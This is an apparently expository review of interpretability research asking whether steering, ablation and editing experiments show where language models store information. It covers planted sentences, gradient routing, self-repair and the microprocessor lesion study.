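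An intervention that starts and ends at natural states may still pass through unnatural ones. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied this with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 28 for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve is a loop for days and months, with consecutive ones next to each other, and has two ends for letters and ages.

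Ordinary steering from one average to another follows a straight line. In an idealised case where the days lie evenly on a circle of radius r, Monday and Thursday are three sevenths of a turn apart, or about 154 degrees. The midpoint of the line between them is at a distance of

r cos 77° ≈ 0.22r

from the centre, far from the state for any day. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the model's probabilities jumped between distant days along such lines, and that unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. When they instead moved the activation along the curve, the probabilities passed through the days in order. They measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model gives without intervention:

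| Task | Along the curve | Along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They then worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural order. The resulting paths followed the curve more closely than straight lines did, though not exactly. For days, the paths matched 77% of the variation in the curve's path, compared with 42% for straight lines.

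Following the curve keeps the activations near states that the model produces, which makes an artefact less likely. However, this experiment provides less evidence than the hidden-bit experiment about whether later steps compute with the value. Layer 28 is near the end of the model, where the activation may already carry the answer. If so, moving it from "Monday" to "Tuesday" changes the output fairly directly. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments manipulate outputs and that intermediate values remain to be tested.

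A well-ordered set of states also doesn't have to reflect knowledge in the weights. In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long random walk from word to word. Its activations formed a curved sheet that matched the grid, and steering along one dimension of the sheet moved the model's predictions along a row or a column. This arrangement of words appeared only in the prompt, so the model represented the grid without having stored it in its weights.

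## Systems whose place of storage is known in advance

Shih and colleagues knew the rule their model had learned, but not which weights stored it. Other researchers decide beforehand which weights will store something, or study a machine whose design they know completely. They can then check whether a method for finding storage gives the right answer.

### Strings planted in chosen neurons

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) planted new sentences in four language models. The sentences were 156 definitions of things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and the models had learned only from older text. For each sentence, the researchers took a fresh copy of a model, picked a small share of its MLP neurons at random, and trained only those neurons' value vectors (their outgoing weights).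 They stopped when the average loss fell below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for each correct next token. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, 0.1% is about 307 neurons.

A localisation method then scores every neuron and selects those with the highest scores in each layer. Its recall is

recall = (number of planted neurons selected) / (number of planted neurons)

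Chang and colleagues compared five methods. "Zero-out" silences one neuron at a time and records how much worse the model predicts the sentence. "Integrated gradients" is the score behind knowledge neurons. "Activations" multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its value vector. The other two, "Slimming" and "Hard Concrete", come from research on shrinking networks. They multiply each neuron's activation by a trained number mᵢ, and Slimming, the simpler one, minimises

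loss on the sentence + λ Σᵢ |mᵢ|

This favours masks that let the model reproduce the sentence with few neurons. Hard Concrete also pushes each mᵢ close to 0 or 1, so that each neuron is almost entirely kept or removed.

The second benchmark used text that the models had memorised in their original training, such as poems, software licences and mailing addresses. Nobody knows where a model stores these, so Chang and colleagues silenced the neurons that each method selected, then measured how many tokens of the text the model still predicted correctly and how much its recall of the other memorised texts suffered. They chose silencing over editing because Hase and colleagues had found that an edit can succeed without good localisation.

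These are the results for Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion weights, when each method selected 0.1% of the neurons:

| Method | Planted neurons found | Fall in accuracy on the target text (points) | Fall on other memorised texts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 48.5% | 29.0 | 3.7 |
| Slimming | 48.3% | 17.4 | 3.3 |
| Zero-out | 16.5% | 14.8 | 1.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 18.0% | 16.7 | 0.9 |
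| Activations | 21.6% | 13.0 | 3.1 |
| Random choice | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Every method did far better than chance at finding the planted neurons, but when each selected about as many neurons as had been planted, roughly half of even the best method's choices were wrong. Selecting five times as many raised Hard Concrete's recall to 86.7% but added many more wrong choices. Recall was lower when Chang and colleagues spread a sentence over 1% of the neurons. In GPT-2 XL, integrated gradients then found only 4.3% of the planted neurons, compared with 1% for a random choice. Dai and colleagues used this score to choose knowledge neurons, but did not rely on it alone.

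Some of the wrongly chosen neurons may still have contributed to the recitation. One in a later layer could relay the planted neurons' output, and another could supply ordinary English grammar. All five methods select neurons that are active or important during recitation, without testing whether those neurons store the text.

### Where the two benchmarks disagree

Chang and colleagues report that the two benchmarks rank the methods in the same order, with the two mask-training methods first and Activations last. The benchmarks agree on the large differences, but not always on the order of the weaker methods. With 0.1% of the neurons planted, Activations found more of them than integrated gradients did in both Pythia models (21.6% against 18.0% in the smaller, 34.0% against 29.3% in the larger). Yet in both models, silencing the neurons chosen by integrated gradients erased more of the memorised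 text than silencing those chosen by Activations. This may be because the planting lengthened the value vectors. Activations would detect the extra length, but that would not help it find the neurons that store text the model learned in the usual way.

Hard Concrete and integrated gradients differ more in how much they damage other texts, which the planting benchmark doesn't measure. When Chang and colleagues silenced the 0.5% of neurons in Pythia-6.9B selected by Hard Concrete, scores fell by 57.7 points on the target text and 14.7 on the other texts. With the neurons selected by integrated gradients, they fell by 32.3 and 4.9. Part of this difference arises because integrated gradients erases less overall. Silencing only 0.1% of the same model's neurons with Hard Concrete lowered scores by 29.2 and 3.8 points, which is about as selective as integrated gradients at 0.5%.

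The damage tended to fall on related texts. In GPT-2 XL, silencing the neurons for one mailing address also made the model worse at other addresses, and silencing those for one quotation from a poem, Shakespeare or the Bible made it worse at other such quotations. Chang and colleagues leave open whether Hard Concrete selects too broadly or the model stores related texts in shared neurons. If the neurons are shared, no set of them holds only one address, and even a perfect method would fail the test.

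They also compared silencing about 300 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 XL with silencing the same number spread over 47 layers. Spreading them out erased much more of the target text, except when the single layer was the bottom one, where silencing also damaged the other texts. This fits storage across many layers. It also makes it less surprising that scores for single neurons missed so much, since Zero-out measures exactly what happens when one neuron is silenced but was not the best predictor of what happens when hundreds are.

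Chang and colleagues searched only among MLP neurons. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) instead looks for signs of memorisation in the attention weights of Pythia models and describes its localisation as indirect.

### Gradient routing

Planting adds one sentence to a finished model. Gradient routing determines where a model learns a whole topic while it trains from scratch. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, change the step in which a network learns from its errors. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss L, a measure of how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a little way downhill:

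w := w − η ∂L/∂w

The program computes these gradients backwards, from the output through each layer to the input. Cloud and colleagues block them at chosen activations for chosen data. If m is 0 for a blocked activation a and 1 for an open one, they replace a with

a′ = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where "stop" passes the value forward but lets no gradient back. Since a′ always equals a, the network's output doesn't change. Only the learning does, because the weights that produce a blocked activation receive no correction through it.

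The simplest test used a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and redraws the pictures from it. The digits 0 to 4 trained only the first half of the code, and 5 to 9 only the second. A separate decoder given only the second half redrew 5 to 9 with an average error of 0.08 to 0.09, and 0 to 4 with an average error of 0.31 to 0.33.

The split needed a heavy penalty on the size of the code. Without it, a network trained on only some of the digits produced codes from which a decoder could also redraw digits the network had never seen. Training history therefore limits what a region has learned, but the region can still carry a new digit because a general ability to encode pen strokes is enough.

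### A steering direction made on purpose

Cloud and colleagues also trained a language model with 303 million weights to have a direction for steering. Wherever the next token was " California", they blocked the gradients in layers 6 to 18 for every dimension of the residual stream except one. After training, adding a single number to that dimension made the model write about California.

The tokens most closely aligned with the dimension included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, though the experimenters had routed none of them there. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once a region of the network has learned something useful for the routed data, it also helps predict related data, which leaves less error for the rest to learn from.

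The routing applied only where the model had to predict "California". The model could learn what usually follows the word in any of its weights. So although the experimenters chose this dimension, its ability to evoke text about California doesn't mean that the weights writing to it store everything in that text. Training encouraged those weights to learn when the word comes next, but the dimension may only be a trigger for many of the facts.

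### What removal takes away

To remove a topic, Cloud and colleagues add extra neurons to a model, route the topic to them, and delete them after training. In a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories, the topic covered any story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. They compared routing with filtering, which leaves the labelled stories out of training. When they labelled every forest story, retraining restored the topic less easily in the filtered model than in the routed one. When they labelled only some, routing removed more of the topic, because the filtered model still learned from the unlabelled stories, while the routed model absorbed much of that learning into the extra neurons. Routing also made the model worse at other stories.

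A larger test used a model with 700 million weights. The researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as " virus" and "DNA", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. They then silenced those 640 neurons, briefly retrained the model on general text, and gave it two virology documents to see how easily it would recover the topic.

| Text | Rise in loss after silencing | Rise after retraining |
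|---|---|---|
| Biology texts to be forgotten | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| The same, leaving out the 20 routed tokens | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| General educational text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

Silencing the neurons immediately made the model worse at everything, and more so on general text than on biology. This result alone would give no reason to connect the neurons with virology. After retraining, however, perplexity was 20% higher on the biology texts but only 3% higher on general text.

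The retraining also did more to restore performance on the general text. Working out how much of the remaining gap comes from routing requires a comparison with an ordinary model silenced and retrained in the same way. Still, the loss on biology stayed high even for tokens that the researchers had not routed, so the neurons did more than raise the scores of 20 words.

### Leaks and later methods

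Information can escape the chosen region in several ways. The virology masks covered eight layers, so later layers could learn from the same texts without restriction. Even within a masked layer, the method leaves one set of weights open. Neuron i of an MLP block, with key kᵢ and value vᵢ, has the activation aᵢ = f(x · kᵢ) and writes aᵢvᵢ. If g is the gradient at the block's output and mᵢ the mask on the neuron, then

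gradient for vᵢ = aᵢ g

gradient for kᵢ = mᵢ (g · vᵢ) f′(x · kᵢ) x

Setting mᵢ to zero stops the key from learning but not the value, because the gradient reaches vᵢ before it reaches the mask. The values, which are the weights most likely to hold content, therefore keep updating. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies this flaw and blocks the weight updates directly. Its method also sets the weights reserved for the unwanted topic to zero during training on ordinary text, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.

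*Memorization Sinks* (2025) shows why this second measure matters. It reserved some MLP neurons for text that appeared repeatedly in training and the rest for text that appeared once, in the manner of gradient routing. The model was worse than an ordinary one even with all its neurons intact. The later in training the reserved neurons were removed, the more its predictions on new text worsened. The other neurons had presumably come to depend on them, as they seem to have done in the virology model. A region can therefore be the only one that learned from certain texts and still help the model predict all the others.

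### What the training history adds

For the planted sentences, the claim of storage has a justification that it lacked in most of the earlier cases. The model could not recite the sentence before the training. The experimenters changed only certain value vectors, and afterwards it could. Restoring the old values would restore the original model, so whatever distinguishes the two models is in those vectors. This argument does not depend on the activity of the neurons during recitation.

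The sentence also has to be new to the model. Wang and Veitch trained edits at random attention heads, so they knew which weights had changed, but the model may already have had the information needed for true answers. If so, the edit only triggered its use. A definition from 2021 cannot already be in a model trained on older text.

Parts of it can be, however. The information that training added about a sentence is the sum over its tokens of

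log₂ (p_after / p_before)

where p is the probability of the correct token. If an unfamiliar name rises from 0.001 to 0.95, training has added about 9.9 bits. If "the" rises from 0.5 to 0.95, it has added 0.9, and the model's older weights supply the rest. The planted neurons store what is new in the sentence, not everything needed to say it. Nor does each of them have to hold a part. As Chang and colleagues acknowledge, training may not have needed all the neurons it was allowed to use, so some that count as missed may store nothing.

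Gradient routing gives a weaker guarantee, since texts on the chosen topic can still change weights elsewhere and unlabelled texts can change the chosen region. The training history gives a reason to connect the 640 neurons with virology, which silencing them did not. Retraining after the ablation adds evidence that the history lacks, by showing how much the model can still recover from the remaining weights.

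### Donkey Kong transistors

Engineers know where a microprocessor's program is stored and what every part of the chip does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console. The simulation covers 3,510 transistors and runs Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

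"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports an experiment that forced each transistor in a simulated chip permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. The paper calls this a lesion, although forcing a unit on is also a form of stimulation. All three games failed for 1,560 transistors, and none failed for 1,565. Another 200 transistors stopped two games, and 186 stopped exactly one. By the usual reasoning, any of those 186 that stopped only Donkey Kong would be Donkey Kong transistors.

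Jonas and Kording call that conclusion grossly misleading. The transistors belong to circuits with simple, general functions, such as adding two binary digits. The chip as a whole does not store Donkey Kong either, because the processor reads the game's instructions from a separate memory. A transistor can be necessary for just one game simply because the others happen not to use its circuit in the same way before displaying their first picture.

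Testing only three games makes such accidents likely. Suppose that a transistor is needed by a share q of all programs, independently of which program it is. The chance that exactly one of three games needs it is

3q(1 − q)²

which reaches 44% when q is one third. A part used by a third of all programs could therefore easily look specific to one game. The chance that none of ten further games would need it is only (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%, so testing more games would soon correct the mistake. Jonas and Kording suggest controlling which instructions the chip executes, so that a lesion interferes with one operation at a time.

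Jonas and Kording's recordings from the chip were also misleading. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of those shown in the paper is directly involved in setting that brightness. Their analysis of which regions influence one another found some real connections and missed others. They had a complete wiring diagram, which made the simulation possible, but their methods still did not reveal the chip's organisation into registers, decoders and adders.

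The study clearly shows that disabling a part can stop one behaviour and leave others intact even though the part does not store that behaviour. It is a poorer guide to how often such a selective effect would mislead in a trained network. The 6502 processor keeps its programs in a separate memory, but a language model's weights both process the input and hold what the model learned in training, so some of its units must store part of that knowledge. Designers also gave the 6502's circuits general functions, while training can make a few hundred neurons specialise in storing one sentence.

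Damage also affects chips and language models differently. Forcing one transistor on stopped all three games in 44% of cases, whereas silencing a random 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia-2.8B lowered its accuracy on memorised texts by only 0.3 points. Because of redundancy, damaging a unit that stores something is less likely to have a noticeable effect in a language model.

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains, but they see little reason to expect their methods to work better on brains. The planted sentences give a reason to expect better results on trained networks, since every method found the right neurons far more often than chance. The processor is a closer comparison when a language model gets its task from the prompt, as when Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama an arbitrary grid of words. A neuron needed for that grid but not for two other tasks would be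 much like a Donkey Kong transistor, because the grid was never stored in the weights.

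## What further evidence a claim of storage needs

Researchers usually have no planted sentence or circuit diagram to check a claim of storage against. They have to ask how much better storage explains the evidence than its rivals do. The likelihood ratio measures this, as it did for edits to single layers:

LR = P(evoked | stored here) / P(evoked | not stored here)

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the unit stores the information after the experiment are LR times the odds before it.

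### How much one success is worth

The experiment on single attention heads gives a rough value for the denominator. Wang and Veitch trained an edit at each of 24 random heads, and five of the edits worked as well as editing all the heads. The following calculation is a constructed one, which they do not make themselves. Suppose that none of the 24 heads stores what the model needs in order to answer truthfully. Edits then succeed at about 5/24, or 21%, of the heads that don't store it. The numerator cannot be more than 1, so

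LR ≤ 1 / (5/24) = 4.8

Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 40%, which would put the upper limit on the ratio between about 2.5 and 11.

Suppose also that exactly one of the model's 1,024 heads stores the information, and that no other evidence favours any of them. Before the experiment, the odds for a given head are 1 to 1,023. A successful edit raises them to

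4.8 × 1/1,023 ≈ 0.0047

or a probability of about 0.5%. Edits would succeed at the one storing head and at about 213 others, and a success does not show which kind of head the experimenter has found. Even with a ratio of 11, the probability would be only about 1%.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that a single head stores the information. If hundreds of heads store it, the five successes may have come from heads that do, in which case they would not show how often edits succeed in the wrong place. The calculation therefore counts against the claim that one particular head stores the information, but not against storage across many heads. The trained edits could also read from a whole layer. A plain steering vector would probably succeed in fewer wrong places, so its success might be stronger evidence of storage.

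To bring the probability up to 50%, further evidence would need a combined ratio of about 213. Three tests with a ratio of 6 each would be enough, provided that they were independent, which means that a rival explanation that passes one test is no more likely to pass the next. A relay violates this condition. If a unit passes on content from elsewhere, it will be active when the behaviour occurs naturally, and the behaviour may suffer when the unit is removed. Repeating such tests adds nothing to the case against a relay, so it matters which rivals would fail each test:

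| Further evidence | Trigger | Relay | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched controls do not evoke the behaviour | Passes | Passes | Fails if any similar disturbance would do |
| The unit is active when the behaviour occurs naturally | Passes | Passes | Usually fails |
| Ablating the unit removes the behaviour | Passes unless there is another trigger | Passes unless there is another route | Usually fails |
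| The effect is specific to one content | Can pass | Can pass | Can pass |
| Rewriting the unit's lasting structure changes the evoked content | Usually fails | Can pass | Can pass |

### Controls and natural activity

A control has to match the original intervention in size and in any training or search that produced it. The number of controls also matters, as it did for random directions. Even if all 24 of Wang and Veitch's edits had failed, edits to up to about 12% of heads might still have worked, so the guaranteed ratio would have been about 8 at best. A ratio of 100 would take about 300 failures in a row.

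Natural activity makes an artefact less likely, as it did for Electrode 17, but is weak evidence of storage on its own. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the "realization effect", people's tendency to take more risk after a paper loss than after a settled one. From 756 pairs of prompts, they computed a direction in the model Gemma 3 4B that separates open accounts from closed ones, including in new prompts. Steering along it did not reliably change how much the model bet. The median change was zero at every steering strength, and the average bet rose slightly in both directions, by 11.80 Swiss francs at a strength of −50 and 7.24 at +50, on a scale up to 1,000.

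Walsh and Barkett also compared matched prompts without steering. Pairs that differed more along the direction did not differ more in the bets (r = 0.072). The model represents the distinction, but there is no sign that its bets depend on this direction. The direction may also have been poorly suited to steering, since it had only a small effect even when the model had to say directly whether an account was open or closed.

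### Ablation and self-repair

If a unit is the only place that stores something, removing it (ablation) should abolish the behaviour. If ablation does impair the behaviour, that is good evidence that the system normally uses the unit, and that evoking the behaviour from it was not an artefact of activating an unused route. But a small effect does not show that the unit was unimportant, because when researchers ablate one part of a language model, later parts often make up for some of the loss, which is known as self-repair.

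In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated the layers of a model with 7 billion weights one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer is ablated and the later layers respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation should also disrupt later layers, but for most prompts and layers the total effect was smaller.

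In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, and some late MLP blocks that normally lower the preferred answer's score lowered it less. Together, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle layers. This model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a model during training and that had been an earlier explanation for why models learn backups.

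Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads in ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

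Possibly 30% of this repair comes from a step in which no other unit takes over. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller number S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

change in the score = (S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

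Suppose the score is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

Opposition that exists before the ablation can also look like repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that account for just over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied it from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1). At each step they measured how much a later unit contributed to the verdict:

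E(λ) = b + γλ

In 68 of the 81 later units that Ahmad and colleagues tested, the contribution changed linearly with the strength of the signal, rather than staying flat and then rising, as it would in a backup that switches on only when the signal is lost. In 52 of them, γ was negative, so the contribution rose steadily as the signal weakened. Such a unit can oppose the verdict in a normal run and oppose it less when the signal is gone. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the results at values in between. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 units because their outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ elsewhere in the models.

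Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that even without ablation, each layer in five of seven model families tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine between their contributions was about −0.2, and the later layer cancelled more when the earlier one wrote more strongly. Ablating a layer should therefore also remove some cancellation. This cannot fully explain self-repair, because GPT-2 shows self-repair but not this pattern.

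Some backups do respond to the loss of particular heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for them by ablating the main heads, then measuring which others had become important. As a control, it ablated 16 sets of three heads, chosen from 5,000 random sets as the closest matches to the main heads in depth and in the damage caused by ablation. This did not reveal the backups. Preventing the change in S left about 80% of the backups' increase in place. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 units of repair, of which 0.51 came from components other than the heads already known to suppress likely answers. These findings are compatible with those of Ahmad and colleagues, since a backup could respond to one circuit's signal in the same fixed way in every run.

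When ablating a unit has little effect, another unit may store the same information, or there may be no second copy. Ablating the unit together with its suspected backups, while keeping S fixed, helps tell these cases apart. If the behaviour survives each separate ablation but not the joint one, the units are redundant, though they could be redundant triggers or relays rather than stores.

### The dispute over "necessary and sufficient"

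Biologists use the phrase "necessary and sufficient" to describe the results of activating and silencing a unit. Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *"Necessary and sufficient" in biology is not necessarily necessary*, argue that this misapplies a term from formal logic. In logic, having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for being a square, so every square has these properties and everything with these properties is a square. A biological cause need not work like this, because one gene may be enough to start a process that another gene can also start. Yoshihara and Yoshihara propose replacing "sufficient" with "inducing" and "necessary" with "indispensable".

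Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reply that geneticists use the phrase as shorthand for the results of two experiments, one that removes a gene's function and one that adds it. Biologists who call a gene sufficient do not mean that it would work in a test tube of water. Anderson and Sternberg see the proposed new terms as a matter of taste.

However, they concede that activating a group of neurons may evoke a behaviour through some of its cells, while silencing the group may block the behaviour through others. Even in a single pair of neurons that controls feeding in fruit flies, activating one might start feeding, while stopping it might require silencing both. The group can therefore be necessary and sufficient for a behaviour even if no single cell in it is both. The same could be true of the tagged cells in a mouse.

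Anderson and Sternberg also distinguish permissive causes from instructive ones. A car needs petrol to move, but a full tank does not make it go faster than a half-full one, so petrol is permissive. The accelerator is instructive because pressing it harder makes the car go faster. Removing either stops the car, so ablation alone cannot show whether a cause is permissive or instructive.

Both sides agree that a unit can contribute to a behaviour even if the behaviour survives the unit's removal. Anderson and Sternberg note that an animal may compensate during the days or weeks it takes to recover from a lesion, and that briefly silencing the same structure can reveal effects that the lesion does not. Faster ablation would not help reveal such effects in a language model, because self-repair happens within a single run and requires no learning.

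Gomez-Marin (2016), in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, questions whether necessity and sufficiency should be the gold standard for explaining behaviour. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, suggests using the same experiments to build models of how neural activity develops and produces behaviour. For claims about storage, "inducing" seems better than "sufficient" because it doesn't suggest that the unit supplies everything the behaviour requires. But whichever word is used, the experiments do not test where the information is stored.

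### Specificity of content

An intervention may evoke the expected behaviour because it has a much more general effect. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tested this for a steering vector meant to stop a model from agreeing with whatever the user says. The vector was a difference of means between cases in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct disagreed with a statement and cases in which it agreed. Buchan presented both sides of 25 topics, such as "cats are better than dogs" and "dogs are better than cats". Some topics, such as the shape of the Earth, had a correct side.

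Without steering, the model agreed 93.2% of the time on topics where it tended to accept both sides, and 95.7% of the time with correct statements of fact. Steering lowered these rates by 88.9% and 14.3% respectively. The vector was therefore not specific to sycophancy, since it also made the model less likely to say that the Earth is round. A test that used only sycophantic answers would have missed this. The vector seems to push towards disagreement in general, and the model's agreement on matters of taste is easier to reduce.

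Activations for the two kinds of agreement lay in largely different parts of the activation space, so the model represented a difference between them that the vector did not use. Testing for specificity can therefore show that a unit is a general switch rather than a store of one content. But specificity alone does not show storage, because a relay or a trigger may also be specific to one content.

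### Rewriting the lasting structure

The most direct test of storage is to rewrite the lasting structure and then stimulate the unit exactly as before, whereas the other tests change or record activity. This test distinguished unit h from the trigger g in the eight-lamp network. In a real model, however, an edit can write new content into a place that never held the old content, as the experiments on facts showed.

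Swapping weights between two models would be a better test. Researchers could make two copies of a finished model and briefly train them on texts that differ in one invented fact, such as whether a fictional tower stands in Oslo or Lima. They would then swap the suspected unit's weights between the copies and ask each copy where the tower is. If the answers also swap, those weights hold what distinguishes the two facts. If each copy keeps its old answer, those weights alone do not determine it. A unit that only relays information, and whose weights did not change during the brief training, would fail this test even if arbitrarily rewiring it could change the answer.

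The planted sentences come close to passing such a test, because copying the trained value vectors into the original model would reproduce the trained one. The test is harder to apply to facts from a model's original training, because two models trained separately from scratch may differ too much for exchanged weights to work. The nearest equivalent in brains, among the cases described here, is the work on new neurons in the dentate gyrus.

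### What makes a state a representation

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three conditions for a network's activations to represent a property. The activations must contain information about the property, the network must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. The edited hidden bit in Shih and colleagues' experiment plausibly meets all three. The bit was 1 in the text, but the edited activation indicated 0, and the model computed the next step from 0. Yet the bit lasted only as long as the run, so a state can represent something that the network carries but does not store.

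The causal-abstraction view requires a closer match with a proposed explanation. Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, compare a network with a simpler program that is supposed to describe how it works. Changing a unit in the network has to produce the same output as changing the corresponding variable in the program:

output of the network after U := u = output of the program after Z := z

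One way to test what a unit represents is to copy its value from one input into the network's run on another. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that unit U represents the sum of the first two. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. Given 4, 5 and 6, U should represent 9, so copying its value into the first run should change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. If U only pushed the network towards the second input's answer, the output would be 15. The test can therefore distinguish a unit that represents a variable the network computes with from one that merely changes the output. But passing it would not show where the network stores the rule for addition.

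James Woodward's idea of causal specificity, from *Causation in Biology* (2010), comes closer to storage. A radio's power switch only determines whether there is sound, while its tuning dial determines which station plays. A cause is specific when many different settings of it produce many different effects. In *Measuring Causal Specificity* (2015), Paul Griffiths and colleagues measure this by how much information interventions on a cause provide about its effect. In the eight-lamp network, switching h on or off at random provides one bit, and setting the eight weights at random provides eight.

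Specificity is not enough to establish storage, because setting the activations of eight relays at random would also provide eight bits. Unlike those activations, the weights last when the network is off, and they differ between copies of the network that produce different patterns in normal operation.

Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes fits this last point, with the weights as the structuring cause. If learning set the pattern, we find the structuring cause by asking what learning changed. A claim of storage therefore needs evidence about how the structure formed.

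### A handle for control

Joshi and colleagues apply a similar standard to steering. If adding a scaled vector αv makes a model more polite as α increases, this shows that v can control politeness, but not yet that the model uses v as a politeness variable. The vector may instead mix several concepts, be one of many that work equally well, or work through a shortcut. They would want to see that the effect carries over to new kinds of text, stays within a limited set of directions, and combines with other interventions as a variable in a program would.

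They place this argument in Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions, which runs from observed associations through the effects of interventions to counterfactuals about individual cases. In their view, average effects of patching cannot show that a unit was necessary on a particular prompt. This problem is easier to solve in a network than in most systems, since an experimenter can rerun the same prompt without the unit. But this does not reveal which concept the unit stands for. Even if v corresponded to a variable, the model might only carry its value.

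The best reply is that some purposes require only reliable and specific control. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version of this view from Neel Nanda and colleagues (2025), who would judge research on the insides of models by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. For example, an operator who wants a chatbot to stop slipping into Chinese needs an intervention that prevents this and has few other effects, but doesn't need to know where the model stores its Chinese.

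Joshi and colleagues answer that success on the tested tasks may not carry over to other tasks unless researchers rule out explanations that hold only for the tested ones. Buchan's vector, for example, reduced sycophancy but also made the model less willing to affirm facts. However, Buchan found this fault by testing behaviour more broadly, without identifying a variable or a place of storage. The practical reply therefore holds when operators can test the conditions they care about, keep the intervention in place and notice failures.

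When the purpose is to remove information, it matters whether a unit stores a behaviour or only triggers it. Suppose a developer stops a model from giving dangerous instructions by silencing a unit that only triggers them, and then publishes the weights. The instructions are still in the model, and someone else may find another way to evoke them.
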